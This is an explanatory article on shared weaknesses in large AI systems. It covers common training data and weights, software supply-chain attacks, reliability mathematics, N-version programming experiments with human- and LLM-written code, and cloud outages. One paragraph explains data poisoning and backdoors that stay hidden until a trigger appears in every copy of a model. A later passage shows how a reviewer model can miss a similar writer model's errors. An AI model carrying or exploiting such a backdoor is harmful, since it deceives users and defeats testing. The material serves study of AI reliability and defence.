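# Shared weaknesses in large AI systems: correlated failure, cyberattack and data poisoning at scale

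## What do the parts of a large AI system have in common?

A large AI system, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, is usually a set of identical copies of one trained model, running on many processors in several data centres and connected to other software that fetches documents or runs code. Operators make the copies partly to serve more people and partly so that when one machine fails, another can take over its work. Engineers call such spare or duplicate parts redundancy. Redundancy works well against faults that affect one part at a time but badly against a fault that every part has, and the parts of an AI system have a lot in common.

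A hospital's backup generator is an example of redundancy. A phone uses self-correction, the automatic detection and repair of a system's own faults, when it checks each piece of a downloaded file on arrival and fetches the damaged ones again. Neither method protects against a fault that also affects the replacement. A flood that disables the main switchboard also disables a generator in the same basement, and fetching a file again does not help if the original on the server is wrong.

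Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Calculations of how much spare parts improve reliability assume independence, so correlated failures make them inaccurate. A failure domain is the set of parts that one fault can take down together. For a power cut, that may be a building, while for a programming error it is every machine that runs the program, regardless of location.

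### One model, from web crawl to agent

A model is easiest to follow when its makers have published nearly everything about it. The K2 Team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, released six language models in 2026 and documented them in *K2-Horizon* (2026), down to the type of server and the training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and that training adjusts.

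Much of the team's text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The team added two more crawls, ClueWeb and HPLT, though HPLT draws partly on Common Crawl. Datasets refined from Common Crawl also made up over 80% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). *Common Corpus* (2025) describes GPT-3's way of processing web text as standard for nearly all language models since. GPT-3 and Llama are now old, and it is hard to establish from outside how far the training data of today's leading models overlap because, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), few projects release all their data.

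In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones trained on 22 trillion, all from one shared corpus. Other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote about 10 trillion of the tokens, and the K2-Horizon team left most of that synthetic text unverified. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and the student can pick up the teacher's habits as well as its knowledge. For example, GPT-OSS ended 73% of the programming tasks it wrote with "Good luck!", which the team removed. Two students of the same teacher therefore still have a source in common, even where the raw web makes up a smaller share of the data than it once did.

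All this ran on servers of one design, each with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and on the software library PyTorch. Machines fail routinely at that scale, so the team's software saved a checkpoint, a snapshot of the half-trained model, about every 250 steps and automatically restarted failed runs from the latest valid one. This kind of self-correction does not work when the checkpoint brings the problem back, as in one case that *K2-Horizon* records. Near step 199,555 the training error jumped. The software went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500 and tried again, but in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the error jumped again there or within a few steps. The run got past that point only after going back to step 196,000, and it ran into more trouble a few hundred steps later.

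Post-training then turned the result into an assistant. For the largest model, the team trained five specialist versions in areas such as search and tool use, then merged their weights into one model. The team finally trained the merged model on worked demonstrations, some of them from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The finished weights are a 758-gigabyte set of files that anyone can copy. The team posted them on Hugging Face, a model hub that holds more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The team also posted 23 quantized builds of the six models. These builds store the weights less precisely so that a model fits on smaller machines.

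Suppose a company offers the largest model to customers from data centres in several places. It might well run the weights inside vLLM, which *Flama* (2026) describes as a high-throughput engine for language models. The K2 Team also used vLLM to run the model that labelled its coding data. The company would probably rent at least some of its machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and spread them over several availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centres that the provider designs to fail independently of other zones in the same region. AWS's *Availability Zones* describes zones with their own power, cooling and networking, up to about 100 km apart.

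Separate buildings may still depend on the same control plane, the software that configures and directs a service. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes are more complicated than data planes, which do the service's work, and so are statistically more likely to fail. Some control planes serve many regions. AWS's *Global services* states that the control plane for AWS's system of user permissions sits in a single region, us-east-1, for nearly all customers. If it fails, existing permissions continue to work everywhere, but customers on other continents may be unable to create or change any. This matters most during an emergency, when a recovery plan may require such a change.

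The last part is the agent, a program that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. Developers rarely write agents from scratch. They use frameworks, and translation libraries such as LiteLLM, which lets an application switch between model providers without changing its code. *ADK Arena* (2026) examined 51 agent frameworks and found that a breaking change in pydantic, a small Python package that checks the format of data, would reach three-quarters of them. The frameworks also borrow from one another, and 74% of those borrowings are undeclared, so a developer who picks two different frameworks may get much of the same code.

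Two studies have tried to map the whole AI supply chain. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production, which led them to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers. They warn that a local shock can become system-wide where a few suppliers control something many others need.

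### The shared layers

| Layer | Which copies have it in common | What one fault there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Machines in one building or availability zone | Shut them down together |
| Chips and drivers (the software that operates the chips) | Machines of the same type, in any city | Crash them, or make them compute wrongly in the same way |
| Control plane | Everything it configures, sometimes across regions | Block repairs, or send out a bad configuration |
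| Software packages | Every system with the same version | Break the system or let an intruder in |
| Weights | Every copy of the model and, to some degree, models derived from it | Produce the same wrong answer to the same input |
| Training data | Every model trained on the text, whichever company trained it | Teach them the same error |

Distance protects against the top row and not much else. For software, AWS adds separation in time by updating the zones in a region one after another, so that a bad update need not hit them all at once. Shared weights are a harder problem, because an operator wants every copy of a model to behave alike.

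### Accidents, attacks and copied flaws

Discussions of shared weakness often conflate three problems that behave differently. One is an accident with a single cause, such as a power cut or a mistyped configuration, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. The damage can be widespread, but the outage normally ends when someone repairs the faulty part. Nobody chooses when such accidents happen, and records of past ones are a fair guide to how often to expect more.

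Those records are a much poorer guide to attacks, because attackers look for the part that the most victims share. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component or supplier they trust. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how attackers in early 2026 compromised a component in the system that builds and publishes LiteLLM, then used it to publish a malicious release that stole users' cloud credentials and access keys. The attackers didn't have to break into each user's machine, because the theft only required users to install the release.

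A copied flaw needs no triggering event. To teach its models to work on code, the K2 Team generated 2.3 million records of an agent solving programming tasks, all with the code in a folder called /workspace. The resulting model kept looking for /workspace even when the code was somewhere else. The team varied the folders from the fourth stage of mid-training (the phase between pretraining and post-training) onwards, but it has published checkpoints from the earlier stages, and those presumably still have the flaw. Repairing an original does not repair copies already made from it, and the image dataset LAION-5B is a much graver example. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. By then the dataset was the basis for the image generator Stable Diffusion and many derived generators that, Cesarano and Monperrus write, nobody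 could fully list.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker places harmful examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known example in which an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if there is a yellow square on it. A backdoored model behaves normally under most conditions, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor, which is present in every copy of the model's weights.

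### Exposed, affected, harmed

Reports of a shared flaw tend to include one large number, usually a count of the systems that contain the flawed part. This doesn't measure how many systems the flaw affects or how much harm it causes.

Fewer systems are harmed by a shared fault than are exposed to it. Three-quarters of the agent frameworks are exposed to a breaking change in Pydantic, for example. But a project that names the exact version it needs will not receive the new release until someone edits that line, and 35.0% of the dependency specifications in *ADK Arena* name an exact version (25.5% set no limit). If the change does get through and a developer's tests catch it, the developer loses an afternoon fixing it. Similarly, every copy of the affected checkpoints had the /workspace habit, but it did its damage in tasks that kept the code elsewhere and did not say where. On those tasks,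 the model needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%.

A small number can also understate the risk. In February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face containing code that would run on any machine that loaded them. That is very few for a hub of that size, but the figure covers only the sources, not how many people had downloaded them or what the code did once it ran. Even one affected system can do enormous harm if it is a control plane.

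### From software monoculture to systemic risk

Worry about sameness in computing is older than modern AI. In September 2003, *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. It was published through the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in the antitrust proceedings of the 1990s. Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States. According to the report, the worms Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". The report called this condition a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single blight can destroy a whole crop. In computing, it means wide use of the same or closely related software, so that one flaw is present in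 many places.

Redundancy protects cheaply against random faults, but adding more machines of the same kind does not help against an attack that can reach every machine with the same vulnerability. The only protection Geer and colleagues saw against such an attack was diversity. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

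Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @Stake right after the report came out, as CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recalls. A journal exchange that included Geer's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) discussed whether software monocultures existed. In 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble the code in Windows Vista to make machines less alike and so less exposed to the same worm. Geer called this "total vindication", but that was an overstatement, since Microsoft had varied its own product and nobody had adopted the cap. The cap also counts only brands, and two brands with half the market each can be built on the same component. For example, the agent frameworks that all depend on pydantic would easily pass a 50% test.

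Writers on AI policy now discuss much of this as systemic risk, a term from finance for the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than just one part, as when one bank's failure brings down the next. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the idea to AI and looks for four signs: the scale of the damage, harm to a group that exceeds the sum of harms to individuals, harm that may be irreversible, and connections that let a failure cascade. The paper also sorts the risk by where it arises. It can come from one model that very many services use, from several models that fail together because their makers used similar data or designs, or from building a model into a large platform or an institution such as a court or a bank.

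The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. It ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold depends only on the model and not on where it is used, so it may miss a small model deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a huge one that hardly anybody relies on. K2-Horizon partly supports their objection. Its largest model uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, and by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter in use, per token) pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The presumption would therefore not apply to this model, however many systems ran a copy, though regulators can still designate a model on other grounds.

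## Why do extra copies stop helping when failures are correlated?

Suppose a part is out of order 1% of the time, and the system works as long as at least one copy of the part works. If the copies fail independently, the chance that all of them are down at once is the product of their separate chances, or pⁿ for n copies that each fail with probability p. A second copy reduces the risk from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, and a third reduces it to one in a million. If failures were always independent, a few more copies would achieve almost any level of reliability.

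Multiplying the copies' failure rates assumes that they fail independently. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 only if the second still fails just 1% of the time when the first has already failed. If both are in a building that has lost power, the second copy is certain to fail too, so it adds no protection.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put this into the calculation. The beta-factor model splits each part's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that hit every copy at once, and the rest strike the copies separately and independently. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes it as the most basic model of common-cause failure. The chance of losing all n copies is then approximately

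βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, three copies and β = 0.1, nine failures in ten are still independent. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The second is 0.009 cubed, or less than one in a million, so the first term accounts for almost all of the risk. The system is about a thousand times more likely to fail than the one in a million given by simple multiplication.

| Copies | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β = 0.1 |
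|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The second copy is still worth adding, since it cuts the risk by a factor of nine. The third cuts it by about 7%, and later copies have almost no effect because the term βp does not depend on n. Halving β, for example by moving one copy to a different power supply, would halve the risk, which no number of further copies can do.

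The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every copy. A real one may disable only two copies of three, or only the machines with a particular driver. More elaborate models allow for partial losses, but the probability that all copies fail still has a floor wherever some cause can disable them all.

### Votes that go wrong together

A spare can take over when a machine stops, because the failure is obvious, but a machine that gives wrong answers looks much like one that gives right answers. To guard against wrong answers, designers run several machines and take the majority answer. AI developers do something similar when they have several models check the same piece of work.

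If five checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only when at least three of them are. The chance is 0.81% for exactly three, 0.045% for four and 0.001% for all five, or about 0.9% in total. Voting therefore removes more than nine-tenths of the errors a single checker would make.

If five checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and half of each checker's errors are common to all five, they are all wrong together in 5% of cases. In the remaining cases, each checker is wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority is wrong a little over 0.1% of the time. The majority's total error rate is therefore about 5.1%, and with 500 checkers it would still be 5%. Nearly all of these errors are unanimous, so anyone who treats five matching answers as a sign of confidence will be highly confident in these wrong answers.

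Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent voters. If any two voters' errors have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the two always err together), then n voters steady an average only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. In the example ρ is about 0.47, so the five checkers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 2.1. Even a correlation of 0.1 sets a ceiling of ten. A hundred such voters are worth about nine.

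How often a majority is wrong depends on how the errors cluster as well as on their average correlation, so the effective number alone can't determine it. In the example, the errors clustered because all five checkers shared one flaw. If the cases instead range gradually from easy to hard, the majority can be wrong 8.2% of the time with the same 10% error rate and the same ρ. Voting can even increase errors on the hardest cases. If five independent checkers are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 68% of the time.

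### Agreement among faulty machines

When machines vote over a network, a faulty one may also send different answers to different machines. Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything, including this. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Even if messages can be arbitrarily late, a group of 3f + 1 machines can still reach agreement when f of them have Byzantine faults, so four machines can tolerate one such fault and seven can tolerate two.

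The group needs this many machines because it must decide without waiting for every reply. Up to f faulty machines may never reply, so a group of n must be able to act on n − f replies. But the f machines that haven't replied may be healthy but have slow connections, in which case all f faulty machines are among those that did reply. That leaves n − 2f healthy replies, which outnumber the f faulty ones only if n is greater than 3f.

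This is a strong guarantee, since it covers both broken hardware and machines under an attacker's control. But it holds only while no more than f machines are faulty, and a shared bug can exceed that limit. If four machines run the same flawed program, the same input produces the same wrong answer on all four. The design allowed for one fault, so four faults let the machines agree on the wrong answer.

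Replicated systems are likely to hit a shared bug in every copy at once, because designers usually feed each copy the same requests in the same order to keep them all in the same state. Robust averaging, which reduces the influence of bad machines on a training run, has a similar limit, since it works only while few enough machines are bad.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The obvious way to avoid sharing a bug between programs is to use different programs. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990) that "copying software will also copy the dormant software faults". He had begun work on an alternative, N-version programming, in 1975. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the finished versions run side by side and vote. Avizienis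 quotes an early form of the idea from the science writer Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended giving the same calculation to separate "computers", who were then people, preferably using different methods.

How much this helps depends on whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first experiment designed to find out. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program read simulated radar points, checked them against 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to fix ambiguities that an earlier project had exposed.

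Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every student so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs.

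Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at their chosen confidence level. Attending the same university did not explain the overlap, because every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

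About half of the 45 faults found involved more than one program. Some were ordinary oversights. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out one of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results at a computer's limited precision.

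Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a theory in 1985 that accounts for such results, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) restates it for AI systems. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If a tenth of inputs are hard, and any program fails on 10% of those and none of the rest, then each program fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000. But every failure falls within the hard tenth, where both programs fail together 1% of the time, so they fail together on one input in 1,000 overall. That is ten times the prediction, even though neither programmer copied from the other.

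In general, if a(x) and b(x) are the two programs' chances of failing on input x, the chance that both fail is

average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both programs, but it can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if the teams have to use methods with different weak points, their programs can in principle fail together less often than independent programs would. Letting teams choose their own methods does not ensure this, which is a reason to specify different methods and not just different authors.

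### The dispute

The experiment annoyed the people who developed N-version programming. Avizienis called Knight and Leveson's method a "casual programming process" and objected that they had not documented the strict rules of isolation and communication that the UCLA process required. On this view, the results applied only to the work of those particular students. Other critics objected that the problem was small and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend.

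In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded to each objection. Their programs had failed on average 0.07% of the time, compared with 27% in the one UCLA experiment for which they could find a figure, though its test cases may have been unusually hard. They wrote that their isolation rules were the same as UCLA's and that some of their programmers had been 3,000 miles apart. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures in such detail that the supposedly diverse programs had little room to differ.

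The critics' best evidence was a UCLA project with six programs. Of the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults. Two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different mistakes, as had happened in their own experiment, and the UCLA group had not tested whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance.

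NASA then ran the test on 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to UCLA's. David Eckhardt's group at NASA, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the group's report, points out that the independent wear of hardware parts is no reason to expect design faults to be independent.

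Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question of statistical independence, which failed both times that anyone in this dispute tested it. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process produces fewer common faults, but they had no controlled comparison to support this. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it was useless. They limited even this conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

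This matters most for systems that must almost never fail. US aviation rules effectively allow a critical aircraft system no more than one failure in a billion hours. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand hours would meet that limit together if their failures were independent. But if one failure in a thousand is common to all three, they fail together about once in a million hours. Detecting so small a β would require observing thousands of failures. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability.

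### Programs written by language models

Cost was the other objection to N-version programming, because few projects could pay to have the same software written three times. Language models have made extra versions almost free, and in 2026 two research groups tested whether those versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They used five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

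Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, thin triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages. Among 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

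*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test of older and mostly smaller models. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. Voting among five programs raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three had already achieved 43%, so adding two more programs hardly raised that share.

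Five programs from one model captured only 24% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. A developer who asks the same model five times in different words therefore gets much less than five independent answers. Combining programs from the most reliable pair of models, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, gave a score of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored alone.

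The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had the same underlying error, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it.

These figures should not be applied directly to today's best models. Nogueira and colleagues also kept only problems of middling difficulty, and their baseline treats all tests of a given kind as equally hard, so some of the correlation they measured comes from hard tests rather than habits the models share. Both sources of correlation make voting less reliable. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though programs written by the same model still tended to fail together. Whether models give the same wrong answers outside programming has to be tested separately.

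Few companies have several models write the same program and vote, but many now have one model write code and another review it. The covariance formula applies here too, with a(x) as the chance that the writer makes an error and b(x) as the chance that the reviewer misses it. Ghanem proposes, but does not run, a test that compares how often the reviewer misses the writer's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the writer makes an error in 10% of tasks and the reviewer misses 20% of planted errors. If the two models failed independently, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected error. If the reviewer misses 60% of the writer's own errors, the true figure is 6%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the broader danger that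 agents built on similar models will fail on the same inputs.

### Backups, replicas and rollback

Copies of data have the same limit as copies of programs, but timing matters more. Replication keeps several live copies of a database in sync by sending every change to every copy, so that if one disk fails, the others keep working. A mistaken deletion is also a change, so it reaches all the copies within seconds.

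A backup is safer because later changes to the live data don't affect it, but it keeps any error that was already there when it was made. Whether it helps depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and discovers that a faulty program has been corrupting its records for 40, every backup it still has contains some of the damage. Keeping a few much older copies costs little and would let the company restore undamaged records, though it would lose the work done since they were made.

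Rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state, is subject to the same condition. It works well after a bad update because the previous version did not have the fault. It fails when the fault is older than the restored version, or when the system goes on to repeat whatever triggered the fault. The K2-Horizon team, for instance, had to go back well past the latest checkpoint. Rolling back a program can also restore security holes that the update had closed, and it cannot retrieve anything that has already left the system. Users who installed the malicious LiteLLM release could go back to a clean version in minutes, but the attackers would still have had the users' keys.

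Automatic recovery can make things worse if it assumes the majority is right. In one scheme for N-version systems, the software repairs a version that disagrees by giving it the internal state of the others. Avizienis acknowledged that this goes wrong when most versions have the same error, because the software then overwrites the one version that was right.

### What redundancy still achieves

Redundancy remains the best protection against faults that affect one part at a time, which happen constantly in a large system. Disks wear out, cables come loose and stray radiation flips bits in memory. Running the same program again on another machine usually avoids these faults, because they don't come from the program itself.

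Voting can help a good deal even when failures are correlated. Knight and Leveson's programs failed 0.07% of the time on their own and 0.004% of the time when they voted in threes, about 17 times less often. Their published failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, the voting groups would have failed about 0.0001% of the time. A designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40, but would still have had a much more reliable system than a single program.

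Ron and colleagues found a smaller improvement. The average number of failures in a million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 groups of three. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. No group of three failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting therefore gave good protection to someone who did not know which program was bad, but it could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

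Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Such a system misses only identical errors, because two programs that are wrong in different ways still disagree. This works for trains because stopping is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and the two-program controller for the Airbus A310's wing flaps could disconnect itself only because the crew had other procedures for landing.

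Diversity also makes some attacks harder. Avizienis pointed out that an attacker hiding malicious code in a system where several versions of a program vote must get the same code into most of the versions undetected, which is difficult if separate teams write and maintain them. It is much easier if all the teams install the same package.

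## Do data centres fail together?

Data centres sometimes fail together, and in several of the best-documented recent cases software spread the failure. A failed chiller usually takes down only one availability zone, but the software that manages the zones is much less separate. Data centres that share no software can still fail together if they depend on the same part of the power grid or are in the same war zone.

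| Event | What started it | How long it lasted | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, Oregon, November 2023 | Power loss at one of three sites | About 6 hours for most functions, 41 hours in all | Many customers could not change their settings, but website traffic continued |
| Northern Virginia grid, July 2024 | Failed part on a power line | Hours on backup power | About 60 data centres |
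| AWS, Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Timing bug in a program that updates addresses | 14.5 hours | One region, plus some functions worldwide |
| AWS, UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Months, with some data lost for good | Three zones in two regions, then a fourth |
| AWS, Northern Virginia, May 2026 | Cooling failure | More than a day | One zone |
| Northern Virginia grid, July 2026 | Power line that came apart | Up to 30 minutes on backup power | About 3,800 megawatts of demand |
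| Google, London, October 2026 | Cable fault, then generators that did not start | 6 hours 8 minutes | One zone, with errors in the other two |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant bug in network servers | 23 hours 50 minutes | More than 70 countries |

### An empty address in Virginia

To use an online service, a program has to look up the service's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries in each region, and AWS updates them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this automation emptied DynamoDB's main entry for us-east-1, the Northern Virginia region, shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025.

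A program called the planner regularly draws up a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in its own availability zone, so that updates continue if a zone fails. That night the copies interfered with one another:

1. One enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it did not check again.
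2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and a faster enactor applied one of them to every entry.
3. The slow enactor then reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The fast enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The old plan now in use was among them.
5. The deletion removed every address from the entry and left the system in a state that none of the enactors could repair.

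All three zones had power and working machines. The flaw was in how the copies of the enactor interacted. If only one had been running, it could not have overwritten another's work.

Engineers restored the entry in a little over two and a half hours, but problems continued for almost twelve more. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes through DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, but its engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the management servers.

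The backlog then moved to the network. New virtual machines started before their network settings arrived, so they failed the health checks that decide which machines receive traffic, passed them soon after, then failed again. In response, automatic failover took capacity out of service, including some that was healthy, until engineers switched failover off.

Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, customers of the data-warehouse service Redshift could not use a common type of login in any region, because Redshift's software relied on a permissions service in us-east-1. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a component there returned invalid account information and locked legitimate customers out. AWS had designed the site to bypass that component if requests to it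 failed, but had not planned for it to return wrong information. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the failure also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

AWS then switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix them. Other regions presumably had the same bug, but the timing that triggered it had never occurred there.

### One building, two power cuts

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. In 2023 its control plane ran mainly in three data centres around Hillsboro, Oregon, far enough apart that one natural disaster was unlikely to hit them all. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) describes what happened when the largest lost power on 2 November.

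The building had several supplies from the grid, ten generators and a bank of batteries. The utility shut down one supply for maintenance, and the building's operator, Flexential, started the generators without telling Cloudflare. A fault at a transformer then led protective equipment to shut off the remaining supply and all ten generators. The batteries should have lasted ten minutes, but Cloudflare's machines began to fail after four. Flexential employees told Cloudflare that staff had to restart the generators by hand, that the door-access system had no battery power, and that the only technician on the night shift had been in the job for a week.

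Cloudflare had planned for the loss of a whole building, and most of its critical services kept running in the other two. But two systems that process logs and analytics ran only in the failed building, and some services that should have survived depended on them. Cloudflare had missed these dependencies because it had never tested switching off that whole building, the largest of the three. It had tested switching off the other two, separately and together, but only the part of the largest that belonged to its high-availability system.

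Less than five months later, the same building lost power again. Four switchboards failed together, apparently because someone had set their circuit breakers to trip too easily, and this cut off both the main and the redundant supply. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024) report in *Major data center power failure (again)* that this time the control plane was working normally within seven minutes, without human help. More than 100 databases moved to the other sites automatically. The analytics platform still depended on the failed building and stayed impaired until later that day.

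Cloudflare lost power at the same data centre twice, which allows an unusually close comparison between outages. Between the two, it moved its configuration databases to run across multiple sites and bought enough spare capacity to absorb the loss of the building. In February it also cut the building off deliberately, which exposed a flaw in its log delivery in time to fix it. The second power cut was at least as complete as the first, so the better outcome came from the software and the spare capacity.

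### A bug that waited three months

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams, failed on 12 November 2026 because of a change Microsoft had made in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports the company's explanation. The change was meant to fix the servers that route Microsoft 365 traffic, but it contained a bug that could make a server freeze under certain loads. Microsoft released the change gradually over several weeks and saw nothing wrong for more than three months. Gradual release works well against bugs that appear at once, like the one in the CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows machines in July 2024, but this bug appeared only under particular conditions. It was also worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker ones.

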